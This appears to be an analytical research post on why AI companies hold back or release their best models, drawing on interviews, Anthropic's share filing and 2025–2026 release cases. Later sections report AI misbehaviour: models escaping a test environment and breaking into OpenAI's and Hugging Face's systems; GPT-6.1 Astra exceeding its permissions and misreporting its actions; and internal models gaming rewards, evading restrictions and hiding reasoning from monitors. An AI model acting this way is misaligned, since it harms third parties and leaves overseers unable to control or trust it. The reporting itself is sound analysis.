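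Researchers who rely on interviews judge whether they have done enough of them by saturation, which *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* defines as the point at which new data add little or no new information about the research question. The number of interviews needed depends on how varied the participants are. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies*, a review of health research, cites one analysis of 60 interviews with fairly similar people in which the themes were complete by the twelfth. In another study, finding themes common to several cultures took 20 to 40 interviews. Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024) note in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* that there is no agreed minimum.

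By these standards, 25 interviews is a reasonable number, though not a large one, for a group that ranges from doctoral students to employees of frontier companies. Field and colleagues don't report whether the last few interviews still produced new arguments, which would have been the most direct way to tell whether 25 was enough.

The interviewees' arguments also make the division into "internal" and "public" look less rigid. Ten interviewees raised the argument that financial pressure will push companies to release their models, but only four clearly expected public release. At least six therefore raised one of the main reasons for release without clearly predicting it.

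## Why would a company hold back its best system, and why would it release it?

The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed gave three common reasons why a company would keep a research-capable model internal, and five why it would release one. Several of these reasons form pairs, because the things that make secrecy attractive often have drawbacks too. The numbers below are transcript counts.

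In 2025 the interviewees had little public financial data to draw on. Anthropic has since applied to sell shares to the public, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), along with press coverage of it and of a later amendment, gives an unusually detailed picture of what a frontier company earns and what it spends on computing power, or compute. The figures cover only one company and the models it sells today. A model that was much better at research could change them considerably.

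### Competitors and investors

The most common reason for secrecy, raised in 12 transcripts, was that releasing a model helps competitors. Stix and colleagues make the same argument. They add that companies might also stop sharing information about their best systems, which could make the race between them less intense.

Selling to everyone except rivals would be hard for an AI company, because its rivals can also be its suppliers and resellers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic, resell its Claude models and compete with it.

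Interviewees in ten transcripts made the opposing argument, that companies need the revenue from releasing their best systems. Participant 23, the startup founder, thought many researchers were preoccupied with superintelligence while the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and show investors that revenue is growing. Some interviewees also thought that no company could hold a model back while its competitors released theirs.

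This second point resembles the problem with price cartels. If every frontier company kept its best model internal, each would lose little by it, because customers would have nowhere better to go. But that is also when any one company would gain most from releasing its model, because it could take the others' customers.

A company that keeps a model internal may see a competitor build something similar and release it first. In an early example cited by Stix and colleagues, an Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic did not offer Claude to the public until 2023.

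Participant 23's figure of $20 billion was about right for OpenAI. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which were made public by the reporter Ed Zitron, not in an official filing. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, so it needed almost $21 billion from somewhere else and had to keep its investors happy.

Anthropic was more comfortable financially in 2026. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.29 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports $16.96 billion for the third quarter. The company made its first operating profit in the second quarter and had a fairly small operating loss of $567 million in the third.

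Anthropic also held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Its purchase and lease contracts required about $69.8 billion over the following 12 months. Even with no revenue, it could have paid that and had about $62 billion left for salaries and other expenses. Holding back one model would cost it much less than all its revenue, so it could afford to do so for some months.

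A company would find it harder to hold back its best system for many years. Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and about half of that is due before the end of 2030. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this kind of spending. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company has to pay for its compute while its customers can leave at any time.

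New models also bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) quotes the company's disclosure that models released in the six months to the end of September brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue, or more than $13.5 billion. Anthropic would not have lost that whole amount by holding those models back, because many customers would have kept using older ones, but some would have gone to competitors.

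Customers may react quickly when a company falls behind. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by less than 50% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were less useful relative to its rivals', but also mentions claims that demand dips in the summer quarter.

All this gives companies a strong reason to keep releasing new models, but a weaker reason to release the best one. A company whose second-best model is better than anything its rivals sell can earn most of the money while keeping its best model internal. Investors might approve. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI. Shareholders who accept that plan may care more about how fast the next model arrives than about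 who can use the current one.

### Using chips for research or for customers

One argument for internal use, which came up in ten transcripts, is that chips serving customers can't run research at the same time. Participant 10, a former frontier company employee, illustrated it by suggesting that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1,000,000 in AI researchers' salaries.

What would customers have to pay for selling access to be the better choice? Normally a company gains by selling something for more than it costs, which here is $100,000. But if the company has a fixed number of chips, it pays for them whatever it does with them, so it has to compare the sale with the research it gives up. Selling wins if

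R × (1 − f) > V + D

where R is what customers pay for the use of the chips, f is the share of that revenue that goes on marketing and fees to partners, V is the value of the research the chips could have done, and D is the harm to the company from rivals getting access to the model.

In Participant 10's example, V is $1,000,000. If we ignore fees and rivals for now, customers would have to pay more than $1,000,000, which is ten times the cost of the compute.

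Anthropic's accounts give a rough value for f. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that in the first half of 2026 the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers, and 66 cents after also paying for partner fees and marketing. Fees and marketing therefore took about 19 cents, which raises the break-even price to $1,000,000 / 0.81, or about $1.23 million.

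Anthropic's customers pay less than that. The company earned $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving them, which is about $684,000 in revenue for every $100,000 of serving costs. After fees and marketing, about $550,000 is left. At Participant 10's rate, the same chips would be worth nearly twice as much if used for research. But if $100,000 of compute replaced only $500,000 in salaries, serving customers would be the better choice.

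Participant 10's rate is also an average, and research becomes less valuable as a company does more of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) estimates that if AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one frontier company's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Anthropic spent about $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or $40 billion a year at that pace. Spread over a million AI researchers, that is $40,000 a year each, much less than Participant 10 assumed.

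But no company would pay its millionth researcher a $1,000,000 salary. Chan and colleagues point out that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work, and that research also needs compute for experiments. A company trying to get the most from its chips would keep adding AI researchers until another $100,000 of compute produced only about $550,000 worth of research, and would use the rest of its chips to serve customers.

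Anthropic similarly says it manages its chips as a single pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive, according to CNN Chile. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, at least 66% of the company's compute spending went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% to serving paying customers. Customers wanted more compute than Anthropic could supply at the time.

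So the ten interviewees were right that a company can give chips to research even when customers are waiting. But much of that research produces models for sale, so the figures aren't evidence that Anthropic is keeping models secret. A company short of chips could still release a model by raising the price until demand fell to what it could supply, or by giving access to only a few customers. Scarce compute therefore explains expensive access or a limited release better than it explains complete secrecy.

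#### What outside buyers would pay

Participant 10's example has another weakness. If $100,000 of compute replaces $1,000,000 in salaries at one AI company, it should do roughly the same at a rival that pays its researchers as much. The rival would be willing to pay nearly $1,000,000 for that compute, so the first company would lose little by selling. The reason not to sell would be D, the harm from making a competitor faster. The compute argument therefore depends more on the competition argument than the separate transcript counts suggest.

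Customers in other fields might pay more than AI companies would. Interviewees in four transcripts argued that outsiders can do things with a model that its developer can't. Participant 4, a frontier company employee, said that companies have "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world, because they know so much less about every field other than AI. A drug company, for example, knows which problems are worth solving and has laboratories to test the answers. If the same $100,000 of compute were worth $2,000,000 to it (an invented figure), selling access would be the better choice even at Participant 10's rate.

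The size of Anthropic's customer base makes this plausible. In September 2026 it had about 5,300 employees and more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. It could not learn all those customers' businesses. Still, a very good model may give customers most of the benefit of the best one. The customers who would benefit most from the best model could get it through a limited release that excludes rival AI companies.

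#### Buying more chips

A company can get more chips over a year or two, although the calculation so far assumes it can't. Anthropic is renting capacity from a competitor, SpaceXAI, and will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available, according to terms quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Anthropic also obtained $5 billion of compute in the third quarter on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term deals and were one of the main causes of its operating loss.

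If a company can buy more chips, serving customers can also pay for research. At Anthropic's rates, $100,000 spent on serving customers brings in about $550,000 after fees and marketing, which could buy more than five times as much compute. But much of that compute would arrive late. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic was using capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months earlier.

The best choice therefore depends on how soon the company expects research to speed up. If it expects steady progress for several years, it should serve customers now and do more research later. If it expects the next 12 months to decide which company leads the field, chips that arrive in 18 months will come too late to help much. This may be why people who take an intelligence explosion seriously find internal deployment plausible, and why Participant 23 thought they overrated it.

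### Copying and leaks

Six transcripts included the argument that releasing a model makes it easier to copy or misuse. An outsider can distil a public model by training another model on its outputs, which doesn't require access to its weights and avoids much of the research that went into it.

Some of the income that encourages a company to release its models may come from customers who use the models' answers to train competing ones, a practice called distillation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that distillation can bring in revenue for Anthropic, even though the company is trying to limit it. Anthropic's amended filing gave no further detail on how much revenue is involved.

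Keeping a model internal prevents this kind of copying because outsiders can't send it questions, but it doesn't prevent theft. Stix and colleagues mention that foreign states or competitors could break into a company's systems and take its most advanced model, including the weights and training methods.

In three transcripts, interviewees doubted that companies could keep their advantage even if they withheld their models. Employees change jobs and take ideas with them, spies may obtain secrets, and other researchers may make the same discovery independently. Security measures can reduce the first two problems but not the third.

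Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an Epoch AI estimate that freely downloadable models trail closed commercial ones in performance by only about four months. It adds that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. This suggests that released models don't keep a lead for long, but other developers could study and distil those models. A model that never left the company might keep its lead for longer, though we can't tell from these figures how much longer.

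If an engineer leaks a training method to a rival, the rival benefits, but the public still can't use the original model. Field and colleagues list leaks among the arguments for public deployment, and leaks do make secrecy less valuable. But two companies that knew each other's secrets could both keep their best models internal.

Safeguards may address the interviewees' concern about misuse and let a company release a model later, but safeguards against harmful requests do little to stop others from copying the model through distillation with harmless ones. Concern about responsibility can also favour release. Field and colleagues list "responsible decision-making" among the reasons given by people who expected public deployment.

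Security concerns can delay a model's training as well as its release. The Indian Express article *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of them. When training is delayed, the company's own researchers also have to wait, so they gain no advantage over the public.

### Governments, business models and culture

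Government intervention came up in seven transcripts as a reason companies might not be able to keep research-capable models to themselves. Apart from Participant 4's prediction of an FBI raid, interviewees described more gradual measures, such as transparency requirements, evaluations and mandatory access for government agencies. A company could comply with all of these measures without releasing the model to customers.

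Later proposals have the same limitation. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report to governments and outside auditors on how far they have automated AI research. They write that existing rules either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies should report. If governments adopted this proposal, officials would know more about the best internal models, but the public might have no more access to them than before.

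In six transcripts, interviewees expected the outcome to depend on a company's business model or culture. Companies that depend on selling access to their models have more to lose by withholding them. A research laboratory inside a large technology company may be freer to withhold its models, because the parent company has other income. Yeni Şafak draws a similar contrast between Anthropic, which earns "substantially all" its revenue from AI, and Google and Meta, which have other large businesses to support them in a downturn.

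On finances alone, we would expect Google and Meta to find secrecy easiest. But interviewees described Meta as having an open-source culture, in contrast to OpenAI's more closed approach. The interviews don't show whether Meta's finances or its culture would matter more if a model were exceptionally valuable. A company's culture may also change once openness becomes expensive.

A company's legal structure can give it some freedom to put other aims ahead of revenue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of other people it affects and with its stated purpose. That purpose is the responsible development of AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect most of the company's directors.

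This makes it easier for Anthropic to give up revenue, but it doesn't determine what the company would do with a research-capable model. Directors could argue that humanity benefits most if they keep a dangerous model internal, if they make a powerful model widely available, or if they use the model for research to stay ahead of less careful companies.

### Selling a distilled model

Participant 18 is the doctoral student who expected companies to keep a large model and sell cheaper ones distilled from it. The strategy works as follows:

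1. The company trains a large, expensive model.
2. It keeps this model internal, both to stop outsiders from distilling it and because releasing it would be uneconomical.
3. It has the large model produce answers to a great many questions.
4. It trains a smaller model to reproduce those answers.
5. It sells access to the smaller model and goes on using the large one for research.

The company has an advantage over outsiders at the fourth step. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the company can train the smaller model to match all these probabilities. Outsiders usually see only the words the model chose. They also pay for each answer, and the company may cut them off if it notices what they are doing.

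When chips are scarce, holding back the large model and selling a smaller one can make sense even for a company with no interest in secrecy. As a hypothetical example, suppose the large model uses $10 of compute per task and the small one uses $2. With $100,000 of compute, the company can complete 10,000 tasks using the large model or 50,000 using the small one. If customers pay $30 per task for the large model and $12 for the small one, the large model brings in $300,000 and the small one $600,000. Because the large model needs five times as much compute, customers would have to pay more than five times as much per task for it to earn more from the same chips.

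The strategy also weakens several objections to secrecy. Customers still get a new model, which matters when most revenue comes from recent releases. Those in medicine or engineering can still apply it to problems the company knows little about. Rivals can distil the public model, but that model is already a copy of the internal one. Field and colleagues note that companies could earn money from outside use this way without giving up their competitive advantage.

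Keeping the large model internal and selling a smaller one distilled from it only works if the smaller model is good enough to sell. If a rival releases its full model and customers prefer it, the company must improve its public model or lose revenue. Improving it means passing on more of the large model's ability, and a distilled model that is nearly as good at AI research would help rivals nearly as much as the original. Companies might try to avoid this by distilling only some abilities, such as general office work, but the coding skills that customers pay for are also useful for building AI.

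Customers' choices suggest that the market for cheaper models is real but limited. Yeni Şafak reports that in August 2026 openly available models handled more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel, while Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Many customers were evidently content with a cheap model for large volumes of work, but others paid much more for a stronger one. Distilled models would satisfy the first group, but the second limits how far a company can let its public models fall behind.

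Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 reduced the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through lower prices and greater efficiency, Tom's Hardware reports. We would expect this if the company were distilling stronger internal models, but there are many other ways to make a model more efficient, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic follows Participant 18's strategy.

### Delay or permanent retention?

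Field and colleagues sorted these reasons by whether they favour internal or public deployment. They can also be sorted by how long a company would keep a model internal if it acted on that reason alone:

| Reason | Transcripts | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Release helps competitors | 12 | A delay until rivals catch up, or permanent retention if they never do |
| Research needs the chips | 10 | A delay, high prices or limited release until more chips arrive |
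| Release allows copying or misuse | 6 | Permanent retention to prevent distillation, but only a delay if safeguards can prevent misuse |
| Companies need revenue and investors | 10 | Early release of a competitive model, though not necessarily the best one |
| Governments may intervene | 7 | Official access or disclosure, with no particular date for public release |
| Business models and cultures differ | 6 | Different results at different companies |
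| Customers bring expertise | 4 | Release at least to selected customers |
| Secrets leak | 3 | A shorter delay, because secrecy loses its value sooner |

Few of these reasons alone would lead a company to hold back a system permanently. The main exception is the risk of distillation, which lasts for as long as outsiders can use the model. Even that reason no longer applies once rivals have an equally good system.

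Under the competitive argument, a company would hold back its best system permanently only if its advantage kept growing. Chan and colleagues discuss a number, r, that measures whether automated research would speed up over time. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1, because new advances then become harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows. The estimates they cite for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed at those levels after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed the work, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

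Suppose one company is four months ahead of its nearest rival. If both companies start progressing ten times faster and the gap is still four months, that lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. Releasing its best model would then give away far more than it would now, and selling older models might bring in all the money the company needed.

This may never happen. Chan and colleagues say that r is substantially uncertain and that the evidence on compute is mixed. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce this kind of acceleration. Rivals would then have time to catch up. Competition and the need for revenue would push the company to release its system after a delay.

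A company that only means to delay its releases may also end up never releasing some models. Suppose it keeps each new model internal for eight months but finishes a better one every four. When the first model is due for release, the company already has two better ones. It may prefer to distil the newest into a cheaper model for its customers rather than use scarce chips to run an old, expensive one, in which case the first model would never reach the public.

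## Have companies held back their best systems since 2025?

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back strong models between July 2025 and December 2026, sometimes for months and in at least one case with no plan to release the model. Over the same period, they kept selling new models that were among the best available. This partly supports both the researchers who expected companies to keep research-capable models internal and those who expected public release. All the cases below come from these two companies, so they aren't evidence of how Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI would behave.

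### Models that outsiders know only by their results

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The public could read the model's solutions but couldn't use it. OpenAI described it as a research system and said it did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. OpenAI presented the model as separate from GPT-5, which it launched a few weeks later, though Field and colleagues call it a version of GPT-5 and date the result to August.

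The result was still recent when the 2025 interviews took place. Interviewees in five transcripts named demonstrations, such as success in mathematics competitions, as milestones on the way to automated research. It was also public knowledge that summer that OpenAI had a model better at mathematics than the ones it sold, which may have made it easier to imagine companies holding back models that can do research.

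Customers almost certainly got this level of ability eventually, whether or not they got that model. In September 2026 OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of very hard mathematics, according to *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart. But OpenAI already had another model for mathematics that it was keeping internal. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts produced by this model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

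Anthropic has also demonstrated a model that nobody outside the company can use. In the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) writes that one of the company's mathematicians used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

In these cases the model stays internal but some of its work becomes public, which none of the four meanings of "remain internal" quite covers. Field and colleagues list a culture of boasting about capabilities among the pressures on companies to share them. The mathematics results suggest that this pressure is weaker than it sounds, because a company can impress investors and recruits by publishing a few hundred proofs without letting rivals use the model.

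### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to just over 40 organisations. The company worried that hackers would use the model to break into computer systems and wanted defenders to have time to prepare. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic's Logan Graham expected other companies to release models with similar capabilities in six to 18 months.

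Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic, quotes him as saying that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The model was therefore internal for roughly the first two months and in limited release for the next two.

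Organisations spent those two months lobbying Anthropic for access. By early June the company had given access to more than 200 companies and governments, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and offered an upgrade, Mythos 5, to the organisations already in the restricted programme. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable diverts requests that look like hacking, and Anthropic's Dianne Penn acknowledged that it would also reject some legitimate security work. Anthropic said it was planning a formal scheme to decide who could use Mythos, but gave no date.

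Later that month, Anthropic withdrew access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a US Commerce Department directive, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 at about the same time, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that only a small group of partners would get the model at first, The Information reported. A source told Axios that the government had intervened in the release because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Altman's announcement came 11 weeks after Graham's forecast, so at least one competitor had caught up much sooner than Graham expected, though it had not yet released its model to everyone.

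Anthropic had resumed releasing models by 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Like their predecessors, they were one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic was responding to complaints about cost, data sharing and Fable's refusals of legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Version 5.2 of both followed on 9 November.

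It is hard to say whether the best system "remained internal" here. The public can use the same underlying model as Anthropic's most trusted customers but can't get all the same help from it. Someone looking for security holes has a weaker product than a Mythos user, though someone who wants help with a legal document probably notices no difference. This kind of secrecy applies to particular abilities, while question 8 in the 2025 interviews was about whole models.

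### GPT-6 Astra and the version OpenAI shelved

OpenAI also restricted access to GPT-6 Astra at first. On 1 September it said that Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its risk framework. Two days later it released Astra to a limited number of organisations and promised access within days to paid ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers. It gave no date for people on the free plan.

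The version of Astra on sale refuses advanced hacking tasks, such as writing a working program that exploits a software flaw. Vetted security specialists face fewer restrictions through an OpenAI programme called Daybreak, and can use the model to confirm that a flaw is real or to analyse malicious software. OpenAI said it restricted the model because attackers could use its full abilities for sophisticated cyberattacks. The restrictions would barely hinder a rival AI company, which could still use Astra for software engineering and so for much of the work of building models.

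Standart also mentions a much clearer case of a model staying internal. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. If it hadn't attacked another company, the public might never have heard of it. Other such models may exist, and we would have no way of counting them.

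OpenAI then decided not to release a model it had built for customers. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. On 28 September the company confirmed that it had cancelled the launch. In internal tests, the model had exceeded its permissions and had not always told the user accurately what it had done. It was more deceptive than the version already on sale.

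OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in other ways and was less inclined to avoid work, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax in *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. She said OpenAI abandoned it before launch because of the very high standard it applies to models it delivers to users. It is unclear from this whether OpenAI's staff kept using the model, since a company can apply a different standard to internal work.

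OpenAI gave no new date, and no later decision seems to have followed. At the end of November, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* still listed the release as halted. Other news outlets have described the model as cancelled or abandoned. The classification of this case depends on which description is right, because only cancellation would keep the model internal permanently rather than delay its release. OpenAI may not have decided. It could also train the problems out of the model and sell the result under another name, in which case "halted" and "cancelled" would both be partly right.

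### What staff told Axios

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The report draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased ones had been difficult and sometimes impossible to control in tests.

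The sources described two technical problems. The first comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and gets a reward for passing tests. A more capable model is better at getting the reward without doing the task properly, including by going around safety restrictions. The second is in monitoring, where researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The most advanced internal models sometimes hid or misrepresented that reasoning. One researcher said that if companies made models smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

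This has led to a debate about whether future frontier models should be for internal use only. Some participants think the companies can solve the control problems, while others want them to stop training new models. One proposed compromise is for the companies to keep the most capable models internal and give outsiders access through specialised products for business, science and mathematics. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that researchers see risks even in internal testing and use.

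An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that Anthropic's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses models internally, and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

Anthropic's reply points to a weakness in the case for internal-only models. Keeping a model inside the company helps a great deal against misuse by criminals, but much less against a model that deceives the people supervising it, because internal models may have access to the company's code and computing power. OpenAI's July incident involved a model that had never been on sale.

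Mills's article is reporting, not a survey. Its "more than two dozen" sources are close in number to the 25 people whom Field and colleagues interviewed, but the two numbers aren't comparable, because Mills did not ask everyone a fixed question and count the answers, and alarmed people have more reason to talk to a journalist than people who aren't alarmed. Even if every source worked at Anthropic, 25 people would be about 0.5% of its 5,300 employees, so we can't tell from the article what share of staff "many" refers to. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that the employees who fear executives will put profit before safety are unnamed, and that Mills includes no response from executives to that charge.

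The report is still good evidence that the debate exists, since it has many sources and neither company's reply denied it. It also shows how the subject has changed. In 2025, every frontier company employee Field and colleagues interviewed said that their coworkers regularly discussed AI that improves itself, though mostly in terms of systems that did not exist yet. A year later, staff were arguing about what to do with particular models their companies had already trained.

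### Anthropic's pause in November

Six days after Mills's report, Anthropic announced its broadest restrictions so far. It had paused the general release of new advanced models until its safeguards caught up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, so the pause evidently applies to models newer than that. Tech Trenches describes a narrower pause on some newer models until Anthropic has better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

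Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had caused this delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and better protect its weights from theft. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would be about half its lead.

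Anthropic has another new rule that applies to the feedback loop the 2025 interviews were about. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei also wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic held Mythos back for about 120 days. A 14-day waiting rule would have taken up about an eighth of that time and left more than three months in which the company's researchers could use a model the public didn't have. A 60-day rule would have taken up half of it, and a 90-day rule three-quarters. A long enough wait would remove most of the research advantage of keeping a model internal, at least if the company released the model when the wait ended. But the rule doesn't cover release, so a company could wait 90 days and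 then use the model privately for as long as it liked.

### How the cases compare with the expectations

The table sorts the cases by the four meanings: delay, limited release, a weaker public version, and no release at all.

| Model | Who could use it | Stated reason for holding back | What "internal" meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model, July 2025 | OpenAI | It was experimental | Delay of the ability by at least several months; release of the model itself uncertain |
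| Claude Mythos Preview, February to June 2026 | Anthropic, then 40 organisations, then over 200 | Hacking | Delay, then limited release |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | A small group of partners at first | A government request | Limited release |
| Research model in the Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI never intended it for the public | No release |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Approved organisations, while the public got Fable 5.1 | Misuse | Weaker public version and limited release |
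| GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions, September 2026 | Vetted specialists | Cyberattacks | Weaker public version and limited release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No customers | Deception and unauthorised actions | Delay or no release, still open in December |
| OpenAI's mathematics model, October 2026 | OpenAI, which published the proofs | None in Mills's report | Unsettled |

Delay and limited release are the most common results, as we would expect if companies have reasons to hold models back but also need revenue. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the week before it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace. Participant 23, the startup founder who thought researchers overestimate the chances of secrecy, could cite any of these releases as evidence.

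The prediction in Field and colleagues' abstract that companies or governments will "increasingly" reserve advanced systems for themselves also partly fits what has happened. By late 2026, both companies were withholding particular abilities from the public, and Anthropic had paused general release of its newest models. But delays have not clearly become longer. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after finishing its training, and Anthropic held Mythos for about four months. However, if AI improved faster in 2026 than in 2022, the four-month delay may have left the public further behind than the seven-month delay did.

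OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly cited safety as their reason for withholding systems, while interviewees talked mainly about competitors and scarce computing power. Some interviewees also mentioned misuse, as the companies did for Mythos and Astra. But OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model itself behaved, which was not among the three common arguments for internal deployment that Field and colleagues found. Interviewees generally imagined a company with a system that worked well and was too valuable to share.

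The US government's interventions in June 2026 kept models from the public. Some interviewees had thought that officials might do the opposite and stop companies from keeping powerful models to themselves.

Computing power played a part in the Mythos case. Anthropic called the model "very expensive" to serve and said it was working to make it much more efficient before any general release, in a statement quoted in the newsletter *AI 162: Visions of Mythos*. A company with a model that expensive to serve might limit access to a few dozen organisations even if the model posed no danger.

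The prediction about research-capable models hasn't been fully tested yet. By the loose definition that Field and colleagues used, both companies already sell such models, which counts against the ten interviewees who expected them to stay internal. By a stricter definition, such models don't exist yet, since Amodei says that AI can't yet build its own successor, though he thinks it may be able to soon. Companies' behaviour in 2026 is therefore only a rough guide to what they would do if AI could do this.

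### Why stated reasons can't settle motives

A company that withholds a model to protect the public and one that withholds it to get ahead both have good reason to cite safety, so that explanation is weak evidence of motive. As a made-up example, suppose the two motives are equally likely, a company worried about safety always cites it, and a company seeking an advantage cites it 90% of the time. Hearing a company cite safety should then raise our estimate that safety is its real motive from 50% to only 1 / (1 + 0.9), or about 53%.

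Actions that require a sacrifice are more informative about a company's motives. If 30% of the companies with a safety motive would delay their own training, and only 10% of the others would, then a delay should raise the estimated probability that a company has a safety motive from 50% to 75%. A company that wanted only to get ahead of its rivals would have little reason to delay its next training run, or to ban its newest model from capability research for two weeks. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was also a sacrifice, since it came shortly before the company's developer conference, where it has presented new products in the past.

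But outsiders can't easily check these costs. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the training run or will see when it starts, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic did move something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus presented the delay as a risk to investors and Amodei's essay presented it as an example of responsible conduct, though both descriptions can be true.

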